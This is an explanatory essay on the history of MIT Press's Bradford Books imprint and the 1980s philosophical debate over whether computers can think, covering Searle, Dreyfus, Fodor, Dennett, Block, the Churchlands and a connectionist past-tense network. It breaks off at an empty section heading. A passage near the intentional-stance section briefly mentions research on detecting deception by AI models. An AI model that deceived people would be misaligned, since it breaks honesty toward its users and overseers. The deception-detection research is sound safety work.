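# Bradford Books at MIT Press and the debate over whether machines can think

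## How Bradford Books began and became part of MIT Press

Bradford Books was a small American publisher of books about the mind. Harry and Betty Stanton started it in the late 1970s and ran it from their house in Vermont. Around 1981 MIT Press bought the firm and kept its name as an imprint. Books published under the imprint carry the words "A Bradford Book". According to the entry *Bradford book* in CiNii Books, the Japanese catalogue of university library holdings, those words indicate a subject, cognitive science or psychology, rather than a series.

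Readers interested in artificial intelligence come across the Bradford Books name because many of the philosophers who argued about thinking machines in the 1980s published under it, including Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor, John Haugeland, and Paul and Patricia Churchland. They did not belong to a single school of thought. Fodor and the Churchlands, for instance, held opposing views about what happens in a person's head when they think.

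### The ideas behind the list

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. In 1978 the name was still becoming established. Dennett, in *Daniel Dennett*, an autobiographical essay for the magazine Philosophy Now, writes that Harry Stanton had hit on the area of "what would soon be called cognitive science". A shared hypothesis about how to explain behaviour drew these disciplines together. Behaviourist psychologists had tried to explain what people do using only stimuli and responses. The newer researchers thought they had to describe how people take in, store and use information between the two. Computers gave them a working example of a physical object whose behaviour people explain in that way.

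Philosophers and AI researchers did not yet understand one another well. Dennett spent 1979-80 in Palo Alto in a six-person group on AI and philosophy, working with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. He could hardly imagine AI researchers more attuned to philosophy than the four in the group, yet he recalls that the members often talked past each other without noticing. He did not work out some of what motivated the AI researchers until late in the year.

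Two ideas from this period matter to the Bradford authors' later arguments. One is the idea of a representation, which is an inner state of a person or machine that stands for something. A chess program stores a pattern of bits that stands for a bishop on a certain square, and it uses that pattern to pick a move. If the pattern is wrong, because of a bug or a mistyped position, the program will play as though the bishop were somewhere it isn't. This possibility of error is a large part of what separates a representation from an ordinary effect such as a footprint, which is the trace of a foot but can't be wrong about anything.

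The other idea is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Hilary Putnam gave it an influential early form in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states of an abstract computing machine. A vending machine makes the comparison easier to follow. Suppose it sells a drink for ten cents and accepts only nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). Two internal states are enough to run it:

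| | A nickel goes in | A dime goes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | Nothing comes out; move to state 2 | A drink comes out; stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | A drink comes out; move to state 1 | A drink and a nickel come out; move to state 1 |

State 2 means "five cents already paid". The table defines that state completely without any entry for gears, levers or transistors, so anything that follows the table has a state 2. A functionalist thinks a belief is like this, only with vastly more connections. The belief that it is raining is whatever state tends to arise from seeing or hearing rain, combines with a wish to stay dry to make someone pick up an umbrella, and leads to other beliefs, such as that the washing is getting wet.

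Functionalism makes a thinking machine look possible. If a mental state is whatever fills a certain role, and different materials can fill the same role, then a mind doesn't have to be made of brain tissue. A programmer can make a computer's states lead to one another in any pattern that can be written as a program. So if someone could write down the pattern for a human mind, a computer running it would have a mind too. This conclusion is conditional and doesn't establish whether any actual machine thinks. A critic can object that there is more to mental states than their roles, such as how a pain feels or what a thought means. Someone else might accept functionalism but doubt that anyone could ever write the pattern down.

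### Dennett's bargain with the Stantons

Dennett was not yet famous, but he was an obvious author for a publisher interested in such questions. While he was at the University of California, Irvine, an AI researcher named Julian Feldman stormed into his office with a memo by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacking the whole field of AI, and urged him to publish a rebuttal. The rebuttal appeared in 1968 and was Dennett's first publication. In 1971 he began teaching at Tufts University, near Boston. Through the 1970s he learned more AI and psychology, wrote papers on both, and came to think the papers would have more effect as a book. He was about to start looking for a publisher when the Stantons came to see him.

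Harry Stanton, a veteran editor from large publishing houses, wanted to publish high-quality books on his own. When he visited MIT, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Ned Block suggested he talk to Dennett. Dennett liked the pitch and handed over his stack of papers on the condition that the Stantons publish the book in cloth and paperback at the same time and give him a veto over the paperback's price. In return, he offered to give up his royalties on the first 3,000 copies, which he notes is more than most philosophy books sell.

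The Stantons agreed after consulting the philosophers Philip and Patricia Kitcher, who were then at the University of Vermont and whom Dennett describes as the nearest good philosophers to the Stantons' ski house. The Stantons were doing informally what a university press does with referees and an editorial board. They asked people in the field whom to publish, then asked others in the field whether the deal made sense.

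Dennett set his conditions for the sake of students. He disapproved of what university presses charged and wanted students to be able to buy the book at a reasonable price as soon as it came out. Publishers usually issued a hardback first, priced for libraries, and a paperback later if the hardback did well. MIT Press was still doing a good deal of this a decade later. According to MIT's *Reports to the President 1987-88*, the Press reprinted 35 of its own hardcovers as paperbacks that year, alongside 129 original publications. Students who wanted a new book had to pay the library price or wait. Dennett's first condition removed the wait, and his veto kept the Stantons from pricing the paperback nearly as high as the hardback.

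The royalty waiver helped to pay for this. If the paperback sold for $10 with a 10% royalty, for example, the waiver would have saved the Stantons $1 a copy, or $3,000 on the first 3,000 copies. That would have been a significant sum for a firm run from a house, especially before sales had covered the printer's bill. Dennett took the risk that the book would sell no better than most philosophy books, in which case he would have earned nothing from it. He does not give the price the Stantons settled on or the number of copies they sold, so his account does not show how many students the bargain reached.

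The library catalogue of Texas A&M University lists the imprint of Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) as "Montgomery, Vt.: Bradford Books". Harry wanted the new business to get noticed, so he devised an advertising campaign with amusing fliers and artwork by Edward Gorey, the American illustrator of small, macabre, mock-Victorian picture books. This was an unusual way to sell essays on the philosophy of psychology. Dennett says the book attracted attention in all the fields that made up cognitive science. Douglas Hofstadter, who came from outside philosophy and had just published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, praised *Brainstorms* in the New York Review of Books and then proposed that he and Dennett edit an anthology together. Soon the Stantons' main problem was the number of manuscripts they received from people who wanted to be Bradford authors.

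Nearly all of this relies on Dennett's account. He wrote the essay at least twenty-five years after the events, and he was friendly to the firm, which his own book had launched. He is probably reliable on the terms of the contract, since he had proposed them himself and had reason to remember them. His sense of how much attention the launch attracted deserves a little more caution.

The Stantons very likely named the company after Harry's middle name. Dennett does not explain the name, but CiNii Books quotes an MIT Press advertisement that refers to "the late Harry Bradford Stanton". The advertisement calls Harry "the founder", but Dennett, who dealt with the Stantons himself, calls both of them founders. He describes them both visiting him, considering his terms and later working as editors in Cambridge.

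### The sale

Harry then fell ill with cancer. Dennett writes that Harry soon had it under control but had to give up the idea of staying independent. MIT Press bought the firm and hired both Stantons to run the list they had started. Hiring them mattered at least as much as buying the firm, because most of a two-person publisher's value lies in the contacts and judgement of the people who run it, rather than in its contracts, stock and name.

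Dennett gives neither the date nor the price of the sale, and MIT Press's brochure for its sixtieth anniversary dates the purchase only to the 1980s. Library records narrow the date, because they list Haugeland's *Mind Design*, an anthology of essays on AI and the philosophy of mind, under both imprints in 1981. The National Library of Israel gives the imprint as "Montgomery, Vt: Bradford Books", with a copyright date of 1981. Texas A&M gives it as "Cambridge, Mass.: MIT Press, 1981", with the note "1st MIT Press ed."

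That puts the change from Vermont to Cambridge in or very near 1981. The contract may have been signed in a different year, because publishers sometimes license or share an edition before one buys the other, and a reissue can carry the year of the original printing. Still, a sale in about 1981 fits both the brochure's decade and Dennett's story, in which the success of *Brainstorms*, the flood of manuscripts and Harry's illness all come before the sale.

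### Why MIT Press wanted it

Frank Urbanowski, the director who made the purchase, was an engineering graduate who had edited science textbooks at Macmillan. He ran MIT Press from June 1975 to January 2003. According to MIT News' *Frank Urbanowski, director of MIT Press for 27 years, dies at 79*, he decided soon after he arrived to concentrate acquisitions and marketing on a small number of disciplines. Many university presses now do the same, for commercial as well as scholarly reasons. A press with forty books in one field can advertise them in one catalogue and take them all to one conference, which costs less than promoting two books in each of twenty fields. A large list in one field also gives an author a reason to approach that press first.

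Bradford Books suited that plan. MIT Press already had strong lists in linguistics and philosophy from the 1970s, and MIT was a centre of research in linguistics and AI. The Stantons added an existing list that combined those subjects, and an editor's reputation. According to the Press's anniversary brochure, buying Bradford Books established the Press as "the pre-eminent cognitive science publisher". The brochure is promotional, but Dennett, who had no stake in the anniversary, also says that the Stantons went on to dominate the field.

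During Urbanowski's tenure, the Press's annual revenue rose from $3 million to $22 million and its yearly list grew from 135 books to 220, according to the obituary. MIT News' retirement announcement, *Director of MIT Press to retire in January*, gives a starting revenue of $2.6 million and the same number of titles. American consumer prices more than tripled between 1975 and 2003, so in real terms revenue roughly doubled, or grew a bit more than that. Neither article mentions Bradford Books. Urbanowski favoured several fields, including brain and cognitive science, architecture, economics and computer science, and nobody has published figures that separate the Stantons' share from the rest.

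Six or seven years after the sale, Henry and Elizabeth Stanton still ran Bradford Books as their own imprint inside MIT Press. The best evidence of this arrangement is MIT's annual report for 1987-88, which lists nearly all of the Press's acquisitions editors with a subject, such as computer science and AI, neuroscience, economics or architecture, but lists the Stantons with "Bradford Books". The Press's net book sales that year were $8.83 million, up from $6.94 million two years earlier, though the books division had only $74,000 left after expenses and had lost $133,000 the year before. College bookstores bought about $1.5 million of the books, roughly a quarter of domestic sales, so it still made sense to price books for students.

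They did not handle all of MIT Press's philosophy books. Laurence Cohen was the editor for science, philosophy and linguistics, so a book on the mind that the press published in those years could have come through either him or Bradford. The report's lists of notable titles don't mark which books were Bradford's.

Harry was on the staff in 1987-88 and had died by the time of an advertisement that CiNii Books quotes without a date. It is not clear from these accounts how long Betty stayed on as an editor, with him or after him. According to MIT, Amy Brand was the Press's executive editor for cognitive science and linguistics from 1994 to 2000 and has been its director since 2015. Her subject overlapped heavily with the Stantons', but it is unclear whether she inherited their list directly or someone else ran it between 1988 and 1994.

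## Could a computer that follows rules think? Haugeland, Dennett and the objections

Haugeland's anthology *Mind Design* (1981) collected the case for thinking machines and the main objections to it. In it, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both philosophers at Berkeley, argued that it isn't.

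In *Semantic engines*, his introduction to the book, Haugeland (1981) takes up an old puzzle about how reasoning can depend on what thoughts mean. Someone who needs milk and believes the shops close at six draws a conclusion from the content of those two thoughts. So it seems that something in the head must read the thoughts and apply the rules of reason to them. But that inner reader would also have to think, so thinking would remain unexplained. Haugeland thought computers offered a solution.

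### How a machine can keep to meanings it doesn't read

Haugeland describes a computer as an automatic formal system. A formal system is a game with tokens, a starting position and rules that determine which moves are legal. In chess, for example, the rules depend only on a piece's type and its square, so a bottle cap can replace a lost pawn. Nothing outside the board makes any difference, a piece is definitely on a square or definitely not, and a player can check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal.

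Chess pieces don't stand for anything, but the tokens of other formal systems do. Take a tiny system that starts with the string `I + I = II` and has two rules for making new strings from old ones:

- Add one `I` at the front and one `I` at the end.
- Add one `I` just after the plus sign and one `I` at the end.

The first rule turns the starting string into `II + I = III`. The second rule turns that into `II + II = IIII`. Both rules involve only shapes and places. But if each group of strokes stands for a number, the strings mean 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4. Each rule adds one to both sides, so it always turns a true equation into another true one. A machine that follows these rules will therefore print only true equations, even if all it can do is recognise and copy shapes.

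Philosophers call the rules about shapes "syntax" and the meanings "semantics". Haugeland's slogan is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He calls a machine that works like this a semantic engine, a term he takes from Dennett. It needs no inner reader to interpret the symbols, because someone has chosen the rules so that following them without regard to meaning gives sensible results.

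The meanings aren't arbitrary either. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as `84-1x5=`, which look like junk. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings of its fifteen signs, and nearly all of them produce more junk. But one of them turns this string into 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 and makes the machine's other strings true as well, which is a good reason to think it is the right reading.

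Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) gave the name "good old-fashioned AI" to classical AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. Its promise rested partly on Alan Turing's proof that one suitably programmed machine can imitate any other machine of the type he had defined. If a mind is a semantic engine, then a computer with enough memory could run it, and the remaining job is to find the program.

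Haugeland saw a difficulty with that job. In arithmetic the rules only have to preserve truth, but truth is a poor guide to conversation. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false, but "2 + 7 = 9" is a much stranger answer even though it is true. Nobody could say what the rules of conversation should preserve instead, though Haugeland half-jokingly suggested "nonasininity".

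He also distinguished two kinds of objection to the idea. The first, which Searle made, is that a machine might act exactly as if it understood and still understand nothing. The second, which Dreyfus made, is that no machine will ever act that well.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle aimed his argument at a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't in the story, because the programmers had supplied a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers thought the program literally understood the story.

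In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and what he hands back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

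Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as three axioms and a conclusion. In the same issue of Scientific American, Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied with a parody in the same form:

| | Searle's argument | The Churchlands' parody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal (syntactic) | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
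| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents (semantics) | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it | Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it |
| Conclusion | Programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it |

Searle denies only that running the right program is enough to make a machine think. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts the brain as a machine. He leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon, but it would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

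Most of the dispute is about axiom 3, which the room is meant to support. According to the "systems reply", the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book and baskets of symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because one physical object can be several machines at once. As Haugeland points out, a computer can run a program that imitates a different computer. A laptop with thousands of saved files might imitate an old games console that has none, even though the console is wholly inside the laptop. In the same way, the man might not understand Chinese himself but contain something that does. Searle considers this possibility and rightly says that the only reason to believe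 in the second speaker is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. The systems reply reveals a gap in his argument, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands.

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they object to what he infers from it. They compare his argument to an attempt in the 1860s to refute James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Someone waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, which by Maxwell's theory produces such waves, and the room stays pitch-black. The experiment proves nothing, because he is waving the magnet about a million billion times too slowly to produce visible light. A man shuffling paper may be an equally poor guide to what symbol manipulation can do. The Churchlands add that axiom 3 is nearly the same claim as the conclusion,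 so Searle has assumed most of what he set out to prove.

Searle answers that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could discover that light was one of them. Symbols as such have no effects except to bring about the program's next step, so nothing remains to be discovered. A real computer gives off heat and a hum, but those come from the hardware, which his opponents say is irrelevant. He also imagines that the man in the room gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. He says that nothing in the symbols makes either reading the correct one.

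That last point goes too far, because almost all of the trillion readings in Haugeland's example yield nonsense, and a chess reading of a long Chinese conversation surely would too. But Searle can make the stronger objection that even the best reading comes from an observer, just as words in a book have meaning only because people give it to them. Haugeland replies that a book is unaffected by what is printed in it, whereas a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met contrary evidence. This would be good evidence that the opinions were its own, though Searle could still say that giving the Chinese room arms and legs would not make it understand anything.

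A computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza, as Searle also observes, but a simulation of an adding machine does add. Someone who already sees the mind as a biological process will expect thinking to be like digestion, while a functionalist will expect it to be like adding. The Chinese room gives neither of them much reason to change their view.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on the program being a list of explicit rules. For networks of simple units that work in parallel, he replaces the room with a "Chinese gym" where each person does the job of one unit. The Churchlands calculate that a fair model of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, and they say such a system might well think. Searle replies that one worker can do, step by step, any computation that a crowd does in parallel. So if the original argument succeeds, it also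 applies to the language models of 2026, however good their answers are.

### Dreyfus, Fodor and the problem of relevance

Dreyfus made a claim that machines could disprove by performing well. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), as Churchland and Churchland summarise it, he argued that AI programs lacked the vast store of background knowledge that people have and never put into words, and the common sense to draw on the right part of it as circumstances change. Schank's restaurant program shows the problem. A programmer can add entries for a customer fainting or the kitchen catching fire, but then the program needs rules for deciding which entry applies, and perhaps more rules for deciding when those rules apply.

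AI researchers didn't take this well. In the same year as Dennett's rebuttal, Papert (1968) responded with an MIT memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. One section is headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", and the next is headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Most researchers expected bigger machines and better programs to close the gaps. The Churchlands write that progress had slowed by the early 1980s. The more knowledge a program had, the longer it took to find the relevant part.

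Haugeland uses chess to show how quickly such a search grows. A player has 30 to 35 legal moves in an average position, so a move and a reply can be combined in about a thousand ways. Five full moves ahead, there are a quadrillion possibilities. If the program could narrow each choice to three relevant moves, it would have only 59,049 possibilities to consider. But no rule for discarding moves is safe, because a move that looks terrible occasionally wins the game.

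Everything relevant to a chess move is on the board. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor considered problems where the relevant information isn't confined in this way. He argued that perception runs in modules, each of which does one job quickly and can't use most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. General reasoning can draw on anything a person knows. A detective may solve a murder because of something she knows about tides, and how far she should trust any one belief depends on the rest of what she believes. A module has limited information to check, so a computational explanation of it is feasible. Fodor thought general reasoning had no such limit and that nobody knew how to explain it computationally.

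Chess turned out to be a poor test of these objections. IBM's Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so it needed far less judgement about relevance than a person does. Ordinary conversation is a better test. As of December 2026, a language model can answer questions about Schank's hamburger story, and about versions with a fire or a fainting customer, though nobody has written a restaurant script for it. Given a bug report, AI programming agents can find the few relevant files among thousands and often fix the fault. These systems make mistakes, but the forecast that computers would never do such things has failed. Haugeland had thought this objection much more likely to succeed than Searle's.

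Dreyfus's own argument has held up better than that forecast. He argued that nobody could make a machine think by writing rules for manipulating symbols, and nobody has. He never ruled out that some other artificial system might think. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and they don't write down what it should know about restaurants. The model runs on an ordinary computer, and its arithmetic is as rule-governed as chess, but Dreyfus was objecting to rules for common sense, not rules for multiplying and adding.

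Fodor wanted an explanation of general reasoning, and a working machine doesn't provide one. Language models show that some computation can pick out what is relevant across a huge range of subjects, which counts against anyone who took Fodor to have shown this was impossible. But engineers who know exactly how they trained a model usually can't say why it used one fact and ignored another. Psychologists who wanted a theory of general reasoning in 1983 now have language models to explain as well as people.

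### Dennett's three stances

Dennett starts with three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. He describes them in "Intentional Systems", an essay in both *Brainstorms* (1978) and *Mind Design*, and later returns to them in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Suppose a chess computer is playing Black, and White has just advanced a pawn that attacks Black's queen.

From the physical stance, you would measure the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to work out what happens next. This is possible in principle, but it would take longer than the game itself.

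From the design stance, you would ignore the electronics and rely on what the programmers built the machine to do. Suppose the program lists the legal moves, looks a few turns ahead and scores the results, counting nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Moves that lose the queen for a pawn will score badly, so the program will probably choose a move that saves the queen.

From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. You assume it wants to win and believes the pawn threatens its queen, so you predict that it will move the queen or take the pawn, unless it has something better, such as checkmate. This prediction takes a few seconds, and you can make it without knowing anything about the program. It would work as well for a rival program or a human player. It is less precise, because the queen may have several safe squares, and it relies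 on the machine working properly. If the computer leaves its queen to be captured for no reason, you go back to the design stance to look for a bug, or to the physical stance to look for a faulty chip.

For Dennett, a thing has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably over a huge range of cases. Critics asked whether a lectern would then believe that it ought to stand still. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replies that you learn nothing about a lectern from the intentional stance that you couldn't learn from the physical stance. With people and chess computers, the intentional stance lets you see patterns you would otherwise miss, and he thinks those patterns are as real as the ones biologists pick out with a word like "herbivore". He also relaxes Fodor's standard for general reasoning, calling it an ideal that all believers approximate but never meet.

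### Block's machine that looks everything up

If behaving intelligently is enough for thinking, a machine with very little inside it might count as a thinker. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine to challenge the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. Programmers write out every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way the current one has and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of everything clever that it prints. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

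Dennett answers that looking things up can be a sign of intelligence. A navigator goes to sea with the hard trigonometry already worked out in a book of tables. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies to use later, the replies would still have been his. So a giant table of good replies would show that somebody intelligent had been at work, even if it was unclear who.

Block could accept that, because he said himself that the intelligence belonged to the programmers. Dennett's stronger answer is that no such machine will ever exist. If the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of thirty turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ branches, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett says that in our world only a thinking agent will ever pass the test. A Harvard blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), likewise argues that no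 memorising machine could pass.

Block wants to know what "intelligent" means, and an impossible machine will do as an example for that. Dennett thinks such examples matter very little. If physicists found something with the inner structure of a magnet that didn't attract iron, he says, what to call it would be the least of their worries. Dennett's position is the stronger one for judging real machines. A language model can recite passages from its training data, but it is far too small to hold a reply to every possible conversation, so it can't produce all its replies by looking them up.

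### The intentional stance and language models

Philosophers and AI researchers now disagree about whether Dennett's strategy shows that language models have beliefs. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), if it is useful to treat an AI system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the strategy as a practical tool that implies nothing about what a system is. The free-will paper is closer to Dennett, who thought there was little more to having beliefs than being predictable when treated as an agent. *AI and World Models* (2026) rejects the strategy, arguing that language models contain no beliefs and that people's instinct to see beliefs in them is dangerous. People do have that instinct, but applying Dennett's test doesn't require it, because the test is whether the predictions come true.

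Experiments can partly settle whether predictions made from the intentional stance come true, and the results so far are mixed. A system can deceive someone only if it believes one thing and conveys another, so researchers who want to detect deception have to work out what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance often helpful for this, but harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A chess computer tries to win whoever its opponent is, but a prediction about a language model that holds in one conversation may fail in the next because the user has worded the request differently.

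## Sentences or networks in the head: Fodor against the Churchlands

Dennett's test for beliefs is based only on behaviour, so something could pass it with almost anything going on inside. Jerry Fodor and the Churchlands wanted to know what was going on inside. They agreed that if people have beliefs, each belief is an inner state that helps cause their behaviour. Fodor thought that brains have such states and that these are built like sentences, while the Churchlands thought that brains probably have no such states.

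### Fodor's case for a language of thought

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor begins with how well people predict one another. A stranger phones him in New York to invite him to lecture in Arizona, and he replies that he'll be on the three o'clock flight next Tuesday. From that reply, the stranger can predict where Fodor will be several days later, which no physicist could work out from the particles in Fodor's body. The stranger assumes that Fodor wants to give the lecture and believes the flight will get him there. Fodor concludes that a theory this successful is probably true, so beliefs and desires are real.

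Fodor explains what beliefs and hopes are in the essays collected in *Representations* (1981). On his account, to believe that it is raining is to have an inner string of symbols that means "it is raining" and that the brain relies on as true. To hope that it is raining is to have the same string but use it differently. Fodor called this system of symbols the language of thought. It isn't English, and a creature could have it without being able to speak.

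Inner sentences would explain how someone can think of one thing in two ways. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, though they were the same woman. If he had a different inner symbol for each description, the two thoughts could have different effects. Inner sentences would also explain reasoning. A brain could derive "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" using only the shapes of the symbols, as Haugeland's semantic engines do. Fodor was confident largely because he knew of no other explanation of how a physical process could handle symbols in ways that fit their meanings.

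### Why the Churchlands doubted that beliefs exist

In *Matter and Consciousness* (1984), Paul Churchland treats everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. He compares it with the eighteenth-century theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Chemists concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than identifying it with oxygen. According to eliminative materialism, beliefs and desires also belong to a false theory, which neuroscience will replace.

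Paul Churchland argues that folk psychology can't explain sleep, mental illness or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball, and that it has hardly changed since ancient Greece. Early theories of motion, fire and the stars were badly wrong, and the mind is a much harder subject, so he thinks it would be a miracle if people had understood it at the first attempt. Patricia Churchland adds in *Neurophilosophy* (1986) that babies and animals solve problems without speech, which makes sentences an unlikely model for most of what brains do. Fodor could answer that a baby has inner sentences it can't say aloud, but that would make his hypothesis harder to test.

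Critics often object that the view refutes itself, because nobody can believe that there are no beliefs. Paul Churchland replies with a parody in which someone defends the old theory that a "vital spirit" makes things alive by saying that anyone who denies it must be dead, and so can't mean anything by the denial. Both arguments assume the theory in dispute, so the objection fails. Churchland's list of things the everyday theory of belief can't explain is less convincing, since nobody expects a theory of why people act to explain why they sleep. But Fodor's phone call isn't decisive either, because a false theory can still predict well. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses while putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Their successors dropped that theory only when they had a better one, and the Churchlands needed a better theory too.

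### A taste as four numbers

They found a candidate in connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Paul Churchland argues that a brain represents things by patterns of activity across many cells. Taste is a simple case. If the tongue has receptors for sweet, sour, salty and bitter, four activity levels give each taste a position in a four-dimensional space. Here are some invented figures on a scale from 0 to 100:

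| | Sweet | Sour | Salty | Bitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange juice | 60 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Lemonade | 65 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Pretzel | 10 | 5 | 80 | 10 |

To find the distance between two tastes, you square the four differences, add them and take the square root. Orange juice is about 12 from lemonade and about 97 from the pretzel, so tastes that resemble each other lie close together. With only ten distinguishable levels per receptor, the space has room for 10,000 tastes, far more than English has words for. (Physiologists now recognise a fifth basic taste, umami, which would add a fifth number.)

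A brain also has to turn one pattern of activity into another, such as the pattern for a taste into the muscle commands for swallowing or spitting. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. Nothing in this process resembles reading a sentence or looking up a rule. Because someone could accept this account of taste and still think that language needs rules, connectionists tried the approach on language.

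### The network that learned the past tense

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the Bradford volumes *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland took up what looked like a clear case of rule-learning. Small children at first say "came" and "went", but later they start to say "comed" and "goed", and they take years to stop. They also add "-ed" to verbs an experimenter has just made up, so many psychologists concluded that children unconsciously learn a rule.

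The network had 460 input units, each connected to all 460 output units, for a total of 211,600 connections. The input was the sound of a verb's basic form, such as "come", and the output was the network's prediction of the sound of the past tense. Each unit stood for a feature of three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of the type that includes k and m. All the connection strengths started at zero.

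An output unit added up the strengths of its connections from the active inputs. The higher this total, the likelier the unit was to switch on:

`probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold) / T))`

T sets how random the response is. In a small demonstration network with T at 15 and the threshold at 0, a total input of 45 gave a unit a 95% chance of switching on. After each output, the program compared every output unit with the correct answer. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program raised the unit's connections from the active inputs by 1 and lowered its threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, the program did the opposite.

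Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the set ten times. They then added 410 more verbs and went through all 420 another 190 times. Most of the new verbs were regular, so the irregular share fell at once from 80% to 20%. For roughly the next 20 rounds, the network favoured forms like "comed" and "camed" over the "came" it had already learned. It slowly recovered, and by the end made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

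The test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never met. It got over 90% of the sound features right, and almost 85% for the 14 irregular verbs. These scores flatter it, because a word can have most of its features right and still be wrong. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore also let the network build whole words and counted every answer with a strength of at least 0.2. For the 72 regular verbs, this gave:

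| Answers that reached 0.2 | Verbs |
| --- | --- |
| Only the correct past tense | 48 |
| The correct past tense and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Some errors were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed". The network mostly added "-ed" to the irregular verbs, as in "catched", but it also produced "wept" and "clung". For comparison, Rumelhart and McClelland cite a 1958 study in which young children gave invented verbs a regular past tense only 51% of the time.

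They concluded that a rule can describe what a system does without being written anywhere inside it. The network also has no separate place for "came", because the same connections hold what it has learned about every verb. Folk psychology, however, treats each belief as a separate thing that can act on its own. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that folk psychology is therefore false if human memory works like this network, a conclusion that suited the Churchlands.

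### Pinker and Prince's criticism

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique. They traced the "comed" stage to the sudden addition of 410 verbs, and argued that children's vocabularies don't shift from mostly irregular to mostly regular at that point. They pointed out that the network received only a verb's sound, so it couldn't learn that "ring" becomes "rang" and "wring" becomes "wrung". They also thought the network performed poorly for something meant to replace a rule, because it got a third of new regular verbs wrong or only partly right.

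Much of this counted against one network rather than networks in general. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network on about 4,000 verbs, and it got nearly all unseen regular verbs right. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues compared networks of the same type with people's answers for invented verbs. The match varied from one training run to the next, and an older rule-based model matched people's answers better. These networks can learn the past tense, but they may not learn it as people do.

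Evidence from children also counts against a simple rule. A rule that adds "-ed" to any verb should appear suddenly and ignore what the verb sounds like or means. McClelland and Patterson report that children pick up the regular past tense gradually and that sound and meaning both affect it. McClelland was defending his own approach, but these findings are still a difficulty for a rule that applies to every verb alike.

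### The argument from systematicity

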